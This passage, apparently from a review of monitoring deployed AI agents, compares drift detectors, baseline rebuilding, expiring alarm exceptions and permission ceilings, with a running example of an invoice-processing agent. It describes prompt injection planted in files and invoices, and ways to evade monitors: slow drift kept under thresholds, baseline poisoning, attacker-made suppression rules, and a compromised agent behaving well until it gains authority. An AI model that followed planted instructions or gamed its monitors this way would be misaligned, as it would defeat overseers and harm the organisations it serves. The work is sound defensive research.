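Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's internal attack team planted instructions in files the agent would read. Some made the agent write its report before checking its findings, and others replaced a web address with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the agent's path. They report no false-alarm rate for this trial, so it is hard to tell how the system would respond to the company's own changes to the agent.

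### Comparing a run with the task

Past runs show what an agent has done, but a user's instructions show what the user wanted done. In August 2026, He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, used the text of the task as the reference. Their monitor, RGE, asks whether the run so far is still the task that the user authorised. It looks for three kinds of departure:

- **Role:** the agent goes beyond what the user allowed it to do.
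- **Goal:** the agent pursues a different objective, or carries on after finishing.
- **Evidence:** the agent relies on claims that neither the task nor its observations support.

Before the run, a language model lists what the agent must establish or complete. At each step, the model converts the latest action and its result into a fixed set of fields, such as whether the action widens the task. Fixed formulas then turn the fields into three deviation scores and combine them over time. An auditor can replay the calculation, but the scores are only reliable if the model interpreted each step correctly.

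He and colleagues first tested whether signals from single steps were enough to detect attacks. They used runs in which an attacker works only through legitimate system tools, for example to copy data or delete logs. They tried nine measures of suspicious steps with three language models, and the best combination had an AUC of 73%. When a model instead scored each whole run for role, goal and evidence, the AUC was between 97% and 99%. This is a large gain, but the model scored the runs only after they had finished.

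He and colleagues tested the live monitor on a harder problem, since it had only the steps taken so far to work from. They built test runs from existing collections of desktop, financial and clinical tasks. In one set, each drifting run began like a benign one and departed from the task at a marked step. With the two larger models, RGE's F-score for detecting drift was above 0.93 in every collection, and its coverage of benign runs was at least 95.8%.

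A second set of runs was more difficult. Each step looked consistent with the task, but the agent left necessary work undone, cited weak evidence or continued after the task was complete. Detection depended on whether someone outside the agent could see that the task was complete. He and colleagues regard this as a structural limit, because the monitor has access to the task and the agent's visible actions but not its internal state.

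Editing bank details goes beyond the invoice agent's standing task. If the finance team rewrote the task when it released the new feature, RGE could accept the edits on the first Monday and flag them on the second. The revised task would then serve as a change record. If the team released the feature without rewriting the task, the monitor would have grounds to flag the edits on both Mondays.

When an agent's work involves machines, a monitor can also check whether values are physically possible. The ConfGuard tests showed that this check rejects impossible values but accepts false ones that are physically plausible.

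### Gaps in the tests

The four main experiments used different sources of information and exposed the monitor to different amounts of legitimate change.

| Method | Added information | Source | Legitimate change in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWAD | Labels for selected records | Analysts or existing datasets | Real drift, mostly with unknown causes |
| AnDri | When patterns recur | The monitored data | Shifts in weather, traffic and server activity |
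| TraceAegis | Order and conditions of tool calls | Past runs assumed to be normal | No category for new workflows |
| RGE | What the user asked for | The task text | Benign runs of the original task |

The agent monitors have the most relevant information, but their handling of legitimate change has been tested least well. Researchers generated most of the attacks themselves, by altering instructions, tool responses or the later steps of a run, so they know exactly which runs are malicious. But these attacks follow the researchers' own idea of what separates an attack from normal work, which may be the same idea they built into the monitor. Real attackers may depart from normal work in ways the monitor does not measure.

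A more demanding test would use pairs of runs that contain the same new behaviour, where someone entitled to approve it had done so in only one run. RGE's test comes closest, because its drifting runs start like benign ones. It could also include runs in which the user extends the task halfway through. If a monitor flagged those runs as often as the unauthorised ones, it would be detecting novelty, even if its F-score were high.

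OWAD's benchmark tests also assume an analyst who never makes a mistake, because they use the labels supplied with the datasets in place of an analyst's judgments. Han and colleagues leave wrong labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD to future work. If an analyst marks a legitimate record as an anomaly, the alarms continue and someone can correct the error later. But if the analyst marks a malicious record as normal, OWAD trains the detector to accept it, and the alarm that might have exposed the mistake may not return. Measuring how often people make this second mistake requires studies of approvers.

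## Documented practice: when baselines are rebuilt

Standards drafts, vend

ors' guidance and product manuals describe four occasions for re-baselining: a scheduled date, a recorded change to the agent, a statistical alarm and the end of an incident. Their recommendations seldom come with measured results, so they are good evidence of what practitioners consider sensible but weak evidence of what works.

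### By the calendar

The simplest trigger is a schedule. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting an agent's metrics for two to four weeks, including how often it chooses each tool and how often it hands a case to a person. The team then updates the baseline weekly if developers are still changing the agent, or monthly or less often if it is stable. AWS considers it a mistake never to update a baseline after deployment, because the baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

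Rebuilding a baseline on a schedule relies on recent behaviour being mostly legitimate. If nobody notices an attack, it becomes part of the next baseline. AWS sends behavioural anomalies to human review, but its steps for updating the baseline do not include waiting for the outcome of that review.

A schedule also depends on the agent staying the same long enough to be learned. The job-interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied had a group of changes about every six days, so a learning period of two to four weeks would cover two to five of these groups. The baseline would mix several versions of the agent.

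AWS also recommends sorting anomalies into three queues. Performance problems go to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review, and security-relevant anomalies to immediate escalation. Separate queues reduce alert fatigue, but sorting by type requires some knowledge of the cause. Monday's edits to bank details, for example, could go into either of the last two queues. A team could avoid this by sorting on possible harm instead, escalating any anomaly involving bank details whatever its cause.

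### After a recorded change

When change records are nearly complete, an alarm that they don't explain can be much more likely to be an attack. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* describes how a company can keep them. The company stores each agent's approved configuration as files under version control. Prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions go into a versioned store with restricted access, and changes to the live system need a written justification and a sign-off. The company regularly compares its development, test and live environments, and raises an alert about any difference that no approved change explains. This should catch small lapses, such as an experimental setting that nobody reversed.

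A team that rebuilds its baseline after each approved change assumes that its change records are complete and true, and that the recorded change caused the deviation. The records are incomplete if a vendor changes a model without announcing it. If an attacker strikes just after a release, the team may wrongly attribute the deviation to the release, because it expects unusual behaviour then and has a record that seems to explain it.

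A fingerprint of the agent can reveal some changes that nobody recorded. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes one for agents that accept another service's terms of use on behalf of a person. Each record of consent includes a hash, a short code computed from the model's name, the list of tools, and settings such as the system prompt. Editing any of these changes the code. Three events then require renewed consent:

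- The service publishes a new policy.
- The agent's fingerprint changes.
- The agent starts to act for a different person.

A fingerprint could also help with behavioural baselines, though Kadaboina does not discuss them. On the first Monday, the new feature changes the invoice agent's configuration and therefore its fingerprint. On the second Monday, the fingerprint stays the same, which suggests that the cause is something the agent received. That could still be invoices from a large new supplier rather than a malicious document.

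In Kadaboina's protocol, the agent reports its own fingerprint, and the service cannot verify it. A company that computes its own agents' fingerprints avoids this weakness, but it would still miss a change that a vendor makes under the same model name or an instruction planted in an agent's memory. The fingerprint also doesn't show how important a change is, since it changes whether someone corrects a typo in the prompt or adds a payment tool.

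Reviewers can learn more by comparing what two versions of the software can do. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day discussion among ten practitioners from eight companies. One new idea was the "capability-change diff", which lists the files, processes or network connections that a new version of a package can use and the old one could not. The participants also said that reviewers can tell little about intent from a single code change, because a harmful edit can look like an honest mistake.

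For the invoice agent's new feature, the comparison might show only that the agent can now edit suppliers' bank details. An approver could then check whether the recorded change explains the deviation. It would explain the edits, but not a connection to an unknown outside address. On the second Monday the comparison would be empty, because the agent had been able to make the edits since installation. Rahman and colleagues describe the idea but report no test of it.

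### Signed deployment events

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes putting change records into the monitoring data. This is the Internet Engineering Task Force draft with two reference windows mentioned earlier. It has one author, and the task force's tracker listed the April 2026 version as an individual draft with no publication stream. A second version, dated 26 August, has replaced it and expires on 27 February 2027. The provisions on baselines are the same in both.

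Under the draft, the software that runs an agent produces a signed event for each action. Each event has a sequence number and a hash of the previous event, so a missing or altered event breaks the chain. Deployments, including new code, an updated software dependency or a new model version, are also events. If the agent's behaviour shifts abruptly and no signed deployment event came first, the monitor raises a signal.

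Sharif's claim that signed deployment events make it possible to distinguish legitimate change from unauthorised drift is too strong. The signature shows which key signed the event, and the required fields identify the agent, the host and the time, but not who approved the change. Sharif lists checking for these events as a defence against attackers who replace an agent's dependencies with malicious versions. But a malicious version that arrives through an ordinary update also produces a signed deployment event. Requiring the approver's signature as well would make the event a better change record.

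The two windows are 24 hours, for scoring recent behaviour quickly, and 90 days, for detecting baseline poisoning. The monitor must score behaviour against both and treat a significant difference between them as a warning. Sharif does not define "significant" or say what should happen to either baseline after an approved deployment.

It is also unclear whether the 90-day window moves. As with the invoice agent's growing call count, a moving window could miss slow change, and a fixed one would eventually raise alarms about ordinary growth.

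The monitor also compares each agent with others that have the same purpose. A recognised authority signs the list of members, which prevents an agent from claiming to belong to a more permissive group. Poisoning one agent's history does not alter the others'. But the comparison only distinguishes a change in one agent from a change in many, and either can be legitimate. It would single out an agent trialling a feature but miss a malicious update sent to the whole group.

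Sharif acknowledges that the framework cannot detect behaviour that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious", and recommends verifying an agent's components before deployment. The draft's worked example is much easier to detect. An online shop's agent that normally pays about $40 at a time starts sending $5,000 payments to a new recipient over a rarely used payment network, at almost four times its usual rate of activity. The scenario is invented, and the draft includes no tests. The August version still lacks the appendix that should define a common format for baselines.

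### After an alarm

Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* (AD stands for anomaly detection) accompanies a set of open-source tools that includes RADAR, a framework for testing detectors. Under the guide's procedure, the team freezes updates to the baseline when an alarm signals drift, and an analyst must approve any significant change before the monitor accepts it. The guide suggests alerts when a key feature shifts by more than 20%, when drift is faster than in the past, or when several related features shift together.

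This is safer than relearning automatically after an alarm. Automatic relearning assumes the baseline is out of date, and an attacker could trigger it on purpose. On both Mondays the invoice agent's call count is 30% above its average, so Abstractions Lab's rule would freeze the baseline in either case and leave the decision to an analyst.

The rule works less well against slow change. Much depends on which baseline the 20% is measured from, and Abstractions Lab does not specify this. Suppose the team updates the baseline monthly and measures each shift from the previous month's baseline. An attacker who raises the invoice agent's calls by 19% a month never crosses the limit, and after a year the agent makes about 1,600 calls a day instead of 200. The other two alerts might catch this, but measuring from the last baseline an analyst approved would catch it in the second month.

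AWS focuses mainly on outdated baselines, while Abstractions Lab focuses mainly on baselines that attackers have poisoned. A team could address both concerns by letting scheduled updates run while the total shift since the last approval is small, and asking an analyst when it grows larger.

### After an incident

The end of an incident gets the least attention in these documents. Abstractions Lab recommends training on data from before the incident and leaving out any period or computer where an attacker may have been present. This assumes that investigators know when the attack began. If the invoice agent's attacker arrived 30 days ago, the team can keep the first 60 days of its 90-day window, but if the attacker may have been raising the call count slowly for a year, the team can't safely use any of it.

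Abstractions Lab also suggests locking systems down temporarily to record a clean baseline. This data is less likely to contain an attack, but it may not represent ordinary work, which would cause false alarms when the restrictions end.

Responding to an incident can change how an agent behaves. Staff might switch off the invoice agent's payment tool or tighten a guardrail, and AWS warns that a setting changed during an incident can remain in place afterwards. The team should therefore restore the approved configuration before the monitor starts learning again. Otherwise, the monitor will learn the agent's behaviour under the emergency settings as normal.

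### Learning periods, locks and rejected runs

Products differ widely in how long they learn and in what they leave to people. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors the use of online services, has an initial learning period of seven days, during which it raises no alerts about new locations. Red Hat's *Using process baselines* describes a much shorter period for software that runs in containers, which are isolated packages of programs. The monitor lists the processes that start in a container during the first hour, then stops adding to the list.

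An attacker who is active during the learning period can become part of the baseline. A shorter period reduces this risk but misses more legitimate behaviour. A one-hour period can miss a nightly backup, and a one-week period can miss the month-end rush.

After the first hour, Red Hat's monitor shows any new process as a risk, but it reports a violation only if someone has locked the baseline. Alauda's *Using Process Baseline* documents the same arrangement and adds that people can still add or remove processes by hand. Locking is a form of approval, because whoever locks the baseline accepts it as a list of what should run. If the list already includes an attacker's process, locking approves that process too, and it stays approved until somebody removes the entry.

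Red Hat's *Advanced Process baselining drift*, a feature request written from a customer's point of view, calls this manual work time-consuming and asks for baselines that the software maintains and enforces by itself. Red Hat's *Implement auto lock toggle per cluster for process baselines* records that an automatic lock was completed for version 4.9.0, as part of a project to raise violations without manual interaction. Automatic locking extends enforcement to containers that nobody would have locked by hand, but it also removes the occasion for a person to check the list.

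*Configure Execution Guardrails*, from the marketing-software company Optimizely, describes a monitor that learns its baseline from an agent's first 20 successful runs. For the next 30 runs, it flags unusual ones without stopping them, and after that it can stop extreme ones. Users can reject individual runs from the baseline, such as outliers or tests, and approve them again later. The monitor excludes failed runs automatically, but an attack that completes normally could stay in the baseline unless someone rejects it.

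A new version of an Optimizely agent inherits the old version's baseline. Otherwise, each release would start a new learning period, during which the monitor would not stop an attack. However, legitimate changes in the new version can cause warnings until the baseline adjusts.

| Source | Learning period | What happens next | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Two to four weeks | Weekly or monthly updates | Review behavioural anomalies |
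| Microsoft | Seven days | Alerts about new locations begin | Classify alerts |
| Red Hat | One hour | New processes appear as risks | Lock the baseline, unless automatic locking is on |
| Optimizely | 20 successful runs | 30 runs with warnings, then enforcement | Reject runs |

When analysts classify alerts, Microsoft has them distinguish false positives from "benign true positives", where the detector correctly reported unusual but legitimate activity. This helps in deciding whether to rebuild a baseline, because a benign true positive may show that the baseline is out of date, while a false positive may point to a fault in the detector that new data will not fix.

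Microsoft also provides a rare report of how a learned detector performed. Its *Cloud discovery anomaly detection policy* describes a detector that compared increases in an application's use with that application's past use and raised alerts about the most extreme increases. Microsoft retired the detector in 2024 because of its high rate of false positives, and concluded that it added little to customers' security. The notice gives no figures, so the case shows that such detectors can fail in practice but not how often they do.

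### A careful rebuild

None of these documents lists all the steps of a rebuild in order. Most of the steps come from Abstractions Lab's guide, spread across its advice on training, testing and access control. We can see how they fit together by assuming that the first version of Monday's events is true and that the finance team's change record explains the invoice agent's new behaviour.

The security team first freezes the old baseline, as Abstractions Lab recommends, so that it still describes the agent as it was before the release. The old baseline will keep raising alarms during the rebuild, but a time-limited exception could suppress them.

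Next, the team sets suspect data aside. Abstractions Lab recommends excluding suspicious periods and giving less weight to doubtful records. Optimizely's reject button does something similar for single runs. For the invoice agent, the team might exclude every run that changed an account the supplier has not confirmed.

The team then builds a candidate baseline from two to four weeks of new data, as AWS advises, without yet using it. Short periods give rough estimates. If daily counts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20, an estimate from 14 days will typically be off by about 4 calls, compared with 1.5 for 90 days.

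Mixing old and new data would give a larger sample, and Abstractions Lab prefers gradual updates to complete retraining. Mixing suits slow growth better than a sudden change. If half the days average 200 calls and the other half 260, the combined mean is 230 and the standard deviation about 36. With a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations, the monitor would accept 140 to 320 calls, compared with 210 to 310 for a baseline built from the new data alone.

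Before adopting the candidate, the team replays known attacks against it. Abstractions Lab recommends injecting simulated attacks, which RADAR can automate, and retraining if the detector misses them. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a monitor that detects when coding agents drift from their users' instructions. The monitor compares each prompt with a set of example sentences. When feedback produces a revised set, the system tests the old and new sets on the same 100 prompts. It accepts the new set only if the AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUC falls by more than 0.01, and marks any result in between as marginal.

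The test is small for such fine limits. Its 50 prompts of each kind form 2,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share that the monitor ranks correctly, so 13 pairs can decide the outcome. Wang also added examples based on prompts that the monitor had misjudged in this test, and acknowledges that the resulting score of 0.92 does not estimate performance on new prompts. Abstractions Lab's advice to add injected attacks to the training data carries the same risk, so a team should reserve some attacks only for testing.

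A rule that demands better detection is also unsuitable for most re-baselining, because the purpose is to make the monitor accept more behaviour, which rarely helps it catch more attacks. It is more useful to list the attacks that the old baseline caught and the candidate would miss. For the invoice agent, the list includes the hidden instruction from the second Monday, because editing bank details now counts as normal. Further tuning can't solve this, since the logs are identical. But the approver would know which attacks the monitor would miss, and could require a phone call to the supplier before any new account takes effect.

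Abstractions Lab requires an analyst to approve significant changes, and separates permission to view the monitor from permission to configure or retrain it. This separation could prevent the person who released a feature from also retraining the monitor to accept it. A recorded approval does not prove that anyone considered the change carefully. Kadaboina recalls a consumer technology company where people spent a median of less than four seconds on the screen for accepting new terms.

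An approved candidate becomes a new numbered version. Abstractions Lab recommends integrity checks on stored models, a log of every retraining and a record of where the training data came from. Wang links log entries by hash so that later tampering can be detected. Sharif requires a signature on any baseline that one organisation sends to another.

Finally, the team keeps the old baseline in case it is needed again, as Abstractions Lab also recommends. The team should note which agent version each baseline describes, so that it can restore the right one if the finance team withdraws the new feature.

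### Permissions with a fixed ceiling

Even a careful rebuild lets past behaviour determine what the monitor will accept. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose an alternative that does not rely on a baseline. They ask when a changed agent may go on using a permission that someone granted to its earlier version. The person who grants the permission settles three things in advance:

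- A *ceiling*, B, which contains every effect the agent may ever have under this permission.
- An initial *active authority*, P₀, which is the part of B available at the start.
- A *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change that the permission survives.

The active authority can vary over time. If the system proposes a new set of permitted effects at time t, the monitor allows only those that are also in the ceiling:

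P(t) = proposed(t) ∩ B

The agent can lose authority freely, but can gain it only by meeting conditions set in the original permission. If a change falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the permission before the next protected action, even if that action would be below the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor believes action a will have, and Eff(a) the effects it really has. The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) lies within the active authority, so

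Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B

The proof assumes that the monitor checks every protected action, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, and that any authority passed to another agent also stays below a ceiling. Its first step also requires that the monitor never underestimate what an action will do. This condition is demanding, and it could fail if a supplier changed a tool's code without announcing it.

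Under Zhang and Zhang's scheme, an agent's record of good behaviour can increase its active authority only up to the limit that the user has already accepted. Many companies give agents more autonomy as they complete tasks successfully, but the agent often produces the test results and error rates used to make those decisions. A compromised agent could behave well until it had enough authority to carry out an attack. The limit is the scheme's main advantage over an adaptive baseline, which an attacker can move by supplying enough acceptable behaviour.

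Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that may make an old permission unsuitable. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent.

| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, prompt or stored memory | Re-examine the agent, and continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Capability | A tool that edits bank details | Recalculate the agent's authority, or ask for a new permission |
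| Delegation | A second agent that checks suppliers | Give it less authority, limited to its subtask |
| Task phase | Moving from matching invoices to releasing payments | Require a check before the next phase |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's document becomes a stored instruction | Track its origin, and review actions with serious effects |
| Enforcement | A weaker approval rule | Block the change unless it comes from outside the agent's control |

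A change of task phase can matter even if every part of the agent stays the same, so Kadaboina's fingerprint would not reveal it. Zhang and Zhang point out that a permission tied to an exact fingerprint would lapse after many harmless changes. The envelope is meant to avoid both problems, but someone has to decide in advance which changes belong in it.

If the invoice agent's ceiling had excluded edits to bank details, the attack on the second Monday would have failed at the first edit, with no need to score the agent's behaviour. On the first Monday, the finance team would have had to grant a new permission with a higher ceiling before its feature could work. After that, a hidden instruction could again make the agent edit bank details, because the theorem limits what the agent can do but does not establish that an action serves the user's intent.

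Raising the ceiling therefore reduces interruptions to useful work but weakens protection. Zhang and Zhang have not measured either effect. They propose replaying tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways, and recording how often permissions persist, actions exceed the original limits, harmless changes cause a suspension, and users must give permission again. For an agent that changes every six days, like the job interviewer, the scheme's practicality would depend largely on the last two figures.

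## Documented practice: exceptions with an expiry date

Rebuilding the invoice agent's baseline or raising its ceiling is a lasting decision, and on Monday afternoon the company may not know enough to make it. An exception with an expiry date gives it until that date to find out.

### When an exception fits

An exception suits a change the company expects to end. During a migration, the agent might query both an old and a new database for two weeks, and then only the new one. Re-baselining would leave the monitor too lenient afterwards, as it would have for the Los Alamos user whose logins rose only briefly. A penetration test, in which testers attack a company's systems with its permission, also causes alarms for a limited time. In Microsoft's example, a test has five days left to run, and Sentinel automatically closes the incidents the security team expects during that time.

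A trial of a new tool is less certain, because the company may adopt or withdraw the tool. An exception lets the company postpone that decision until it has some experience with the tool.

The hardest case is a deviation that nobody can explain but that would be disruptive to block. Stopping the invoice agent could leave suppliers unpaid, so the team might let it keep running while it investigates. The team would be betting that a few more days of the behaviour will do less harm than stopping the agent, and the exception needs tighter limits than a trial where the cause is known.

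Many products offer a *suppression rule*, which hides or closes alarms that match stated conditions. Like an exception, it leaves the baseline unchanged. But a rule with no end date has much the same effect as re-baselining, without the tests that a careful rebuild would include.

### Writing one out

Suppose that the finance team says it released the bank-details feature as a trial, and that each edit takes six calls. Monday's 60 extra calls then correspond to ten edits. A 14-day exception might look like this:

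| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entity | The invoice agent, and no other finance agent |
| Behaviour allowed | Up to 10 edits of bank details a day, only for suppliers whose own invoices carry new details, and up to 310 calls a day in total |
| Reason | Trial of the new feature, with the number of its change record |
| Owner | The finance manager running the trial |
| Approver | A member of the security team who did not work on the feature |
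| Start and end | 5 October 2026, 14:00, to 19 October 2026, 14:00 |
| Added monitoring | Staff phone each supplier, on a number already on file, before paying into a new account |
| Data | Stored, but kept out of the baseline |
| At expiry | The agent loses access to the tool and the usual alarms resume, unless the approver has accepted the change |

The limit of 310 calls is the old alarm threshold of 250 plus the 60 extra calls. Anything else unusual, such as a fifth tool, still raises an alarm.

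The daily cap limits the damage to 140 edits over the two weeks. It would not expose the attack on the second Monday, which also involved ten edits. The phone calls could expose it on the first day. Staff should also check Monday's earlier edits, which the agent made before the exception began.

When most suppression rules end, the alarms come back but the agent can still use the tool. The entry for expiry also ends the permission, so if everyone forgets about the trial, the feature stops working and somebody is likely to notice.

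### End dates and defaults

Exceptions are more likely to have an end date if the software supplies one by default. In Microsoft Sentinel, an analyst can create an exception directly from an incident, and it expires after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a later time. Until then, Sentinel closes matching incidents and records the reason. A permanent exception requires changing the detection rule itself, which is usually an engineer's job. The temporary exception is therefore easier to create, which seems the right design.

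Google's defaults are less helpful. Its Security Command Center, which reports threats and weaknesses in cloud systems, has "dynamic" mute rules that can expire and "static" ones that can't. Google Cloud's *Mute findings in Security Command Center* recommends using only dynamic rules. But according to Google Cloud's *Manage mute rules*, a rule created from the command line is static unless the user specifies otherwise, and the sample programs in Go, Java and Python all create static rules. A static rule also overrides a dynamic one, so a forgotten static rule can keep a finding hidden after the dynamic rule has expired.

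GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, archives findings that match a suppression rule for as long as the rule exists. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* mentions no end date for these rules. Someone has to notice that a rule no longer describes expected behaviour and delete it, as AWS's *Deleting suppression rules in GuardDuty* explains.

The threat-detection service Defender for Cloud once limited suppression rules to six months, according to Microsoft's *Suppress alerts from Defender for Cloud*, but now lets them run without a time limit. In mid-2025, by contrast, Microsoft began requiring an end date, at most 60 days away, for a test mode in Defender for Identity. Its stated aim was to reduce the risk of test settings staying in place too long.

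### Records of approved deviations

Azure Policy, which checks cloud resources against a company's rules, has one of the more complete formats for exceptions, which it calls exemptions. An exemption is either a "waiver", which temporarily accepts that a resource breaks a rule, or "mitigated", which means the company achieves the rule's purpose another way. Whoever creates an exemption needs a special permission on top of ordinary write access. When the end date passes, the exemption stops applying but stays on record.

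Microsoft's example exemption lists the team that requested it, the approver, the approval date (26 July 2020) and a ticket number. The stated reason is that the resource will be deleted by the end of the quarter, and the exemption ends on 31 December. If "the quarter" means the one under way at the time of approval, the exemption lasts three months longer than the reason justifies. All these details are optional, including the end date, though Microsoft's *Policy waiver exemptions must expire* describes a check that waivers end within a maximum number of days.

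The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, also covers exceptions. There, a baseline is a set of approved settings instead of a learned model of behaviour. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, published by the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, reproduces the relevant controls:

- CM-6 requires an organisation to identify, document and approve deviations from its settings, based on operational requirements.
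- CM-8(6) adds approved deviations to the inventory of system components.
- CM-7(8) covers programs that come without source code or from sources offering little or no warranty. It allows exceptions only for compelling needs and with a senior official's approval.

None of these controls requires an end date, so an organisation can remain compliant while relying on a deviation it approved years ago. FedRAMP requires CM-6 for three classes of service but does not require CM-8(6) for any. The inventory would help with the invoice agent, because anyone investigating a later alarm could see which deviations the company had already accepted.

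### Data recorded during the exception

Microsoft, Google and AWS do not specify in their guidance on exceptions whether data recorded during an exception may enter the next baseline. If that data is included, a monitor with a moving window can keep treating the excepted behaviour as normal after the exception expires.

Suppose the data do enter the invoice agent's 90-day window. After 14 days at about 260 calls, the mean has risen from 200 to 209 and the standard deviation from 20 to about 29.5. A day with 260 calls now scores 1.7, well below the threshold of 2.5. The fourth tool, with ten edits on each of 14 days and none on the other 76, has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 3.6. A day with ten edits scores 2.3, which also raises no alarm.

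The exception has therefore reset the baseline without anyone's approval. Even if the finance team withdraws the feature on 19 October, the monitor will accept ten edits a day for about another 11 weeks, until the trial starts to drop out of the window. During that time, it would also accept ten edits a day from an attacker.

A baseline with a shorter lookback period adapts faster to new behaviour. Unless Microsoft removes the records, a 14-day exception could fill Sentinel's shortest lookback period, which is 10 days. A monitor that excludes flagged data from training may have a related problem. If suppression prevents the alarm from registering, the monitor may treat the data as unflagged and learn from them.

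Excluding the data preserves the old baseline but lets it go out of date. Over two weeks this makes little difference, because growth of 0.2 calls a day leaves the baseline less than 3 calls behind. A long exception would bring back the false alarms of a fixed baseline. The team could exclude only the fourth tool's calls and keep updating the baseline from the rest, but the extra supplier lookups would still raise the other counts.

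It is probably best to store the data separately until the exception ends. If the company withdraws the feature, the monitor has not learned from the trial, and investigators still have the records. If the company adopts it, two weeks of data are ready for rebuilding the baseline properly, and staff have already checked the new accounts by phone. If the cause is still unknown, the data stay out of the baseline.

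### How exceptions fail

An end date achieves little if people extend it without looking. *Automatically Extend Multiple Suppression Rules on Security Alerts* (BojanMagusic1, 2021), a post on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, presents a tool that makes this easy. Each day the tool collects the suppression rules that are about to expire and sends one email with two choices, "Extend All" and "Do Nothing". The post gives the example of a penetration test that needs three more weeks. If the recipient chooses "Extend All", the tool also extends any unrelated rule that expires in that period.

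Six renewals of a 14-day exception bring its length to 98 days, which is longer than the invoice agent's reference window. If data from this period enter the baseline, the window no longer contains anything from before the exception. A limit on each end date doesn't prevent this, so the company should limit the total length and require a new reason for each renewal. An approver who sees many such requests may still stop reading them.

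The guidance from Microsoft, Google and AWS includes no figures on how often customers renew exceptions or forget them. A company that uses Azure Policy could collect its own figures, because the service keeps expired exemptions on record.

An exception can also cover too much. In Defender for Cloud, a rule with no resource specified applies to every resource in the subscription, the account that holds a set of cloud resources. Sentinel lets an analyst widen an exception from one internet address to a whole network, though Microsoft also suggests combining conditions, such as an address and a user, to avoid missing attacks. AWS warns that GuardDuty cannot use archived findings to recognise multi-stage attacks. If a company suppresses every finding about a group of containers, GuardDuty may miss an attacker who breaks into a container, steals credentials and then reads sensitive data.

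Several products show which past alarms a proposed rule would have hidden. This helps with a noisy alarm that has a long history. It is less useful for the invoice agent's fourth tool, which had raised no alarm before Monday, because a rule allowing ten edits a day would hide the same single alarm as a rule allowing unlimited edits.

An attacker may also be active while the exception applies. During a penetration test, a rule that closes all incidents of a certain kind will also close those caused by a real intruder. Limiting the rule to the testers' accounts and addresses reduces the risk. For the invoice agent, no such limit would separate the attack from the feature, so the company has to rely on the phone calls.

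Attackers with the necessary access can create exceptions too. Elastic's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* describes a detector that raises a low-severity alert when someone creates a suppression rule in Azure. Most of these alerts probably come from routine changes, so a reviewer would have to compare them with approved requests.

### Reducing authority while the agent is in doubt

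An exception leaves the agent free to act while the company investigates. The company could instead limit what the agent may do until there is evidence that the changed agent is safe. Shajari (2026) proposes a system for this in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*.

Like Zhang and Zhang, whose work Shajari calls the closest parallel, the system starts from a ceiling set by the person who authorises the agent. How much of that authority the agent may use at a given time depends on evidence, such as test results. Evidence counts only if it meets two conditions:

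eligible evidence = {e : e is valid now, and e applies to the agent's current state}

A test of version 17 of an agent may be genuine and recent, and therefore valid, yet no longer apply once the agent has become version 18. The eligible evidence supports certain claims, for example that the agent uses its tools reliably. A policy then turns the claims into permissions:

effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, eligible evidence, supported claims, policy) ≤ ceiling

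Authority can fall when evidence stops applying and recover when new evidence arrives. If an agent changes by learning, Shajari suggests three possible responses, which a company can combine:

- Restrict selected powers to a sandbox, to recommendations or to actions that a person approves, until there is new evidence.
- Keep only those powers whose supporting evidence still applies.
- Keep the earlier authority if the existing evidence explicitly covers the changed agent and the policy still accepts it.

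A deviation can also count as evidence, though Shajari does not treat one anomaly as proof of failure. A policy might require action on mild anomalies only if they persist, but immediate action on a severe and credible one.

The system also checks whether an agent's authority has changed since a waiting action was approved. It gives each change in effective authority a new number, called an epoch. If the system approves a trade in epoch 41 and the agent's authority shrinks before the trade goes through, the system rejects the trade because its epoch number is out of date. The invoice agent's exception needs a similar check, or an edit queued just before 14:00 on 19 October could take effect after the exception has ended.

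The main attraction is that the company can limit the harm without first finding the cause. There is still little evidence for the system. Shajari tested a prototype with scripted scenarios in simulated trading, where it reduced and restored authority and rejected outdated actions as designed. These tests don't measure how many attacks the system would stop or how much legitimate work it would delay. An attacker who wanted to disrupt payments might cause deviations on purpose to make the agent lose its authority.

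If the first response were applied on Monday, the invoice agent could still match invoices and propose changes to bank details, but a person would have to approve each change. At ten changes a day, the workload is manageable. The protection depends on whether that person phones the supplier to check or just clicks "approve".

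## Studies of the people who approve changes

An approver who only rereads the invoice agent's log can't tell the two Mondays apart any better than a detector can. But an approver can also ask the finance team whether anyone planned the change, and requiring approval makes a named person accountable for the decision. The closest studies of how well people do this job cover security analysts, people who see warnings in browsers and messaging apps, and programmers who supervise coding agents.

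### Knowledge from outside the log

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that investigate an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement, of the share of alarms that were false. Survey respondents gave quite different figures. One said that 1 in 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

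The interviews are more useful for understanding why the alarms occur. Many were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", which Microsoft calls "benign true positives". For example, one company sold a fold-down table under a name that is also a database command, so every sale raised an alarm about a database attack.

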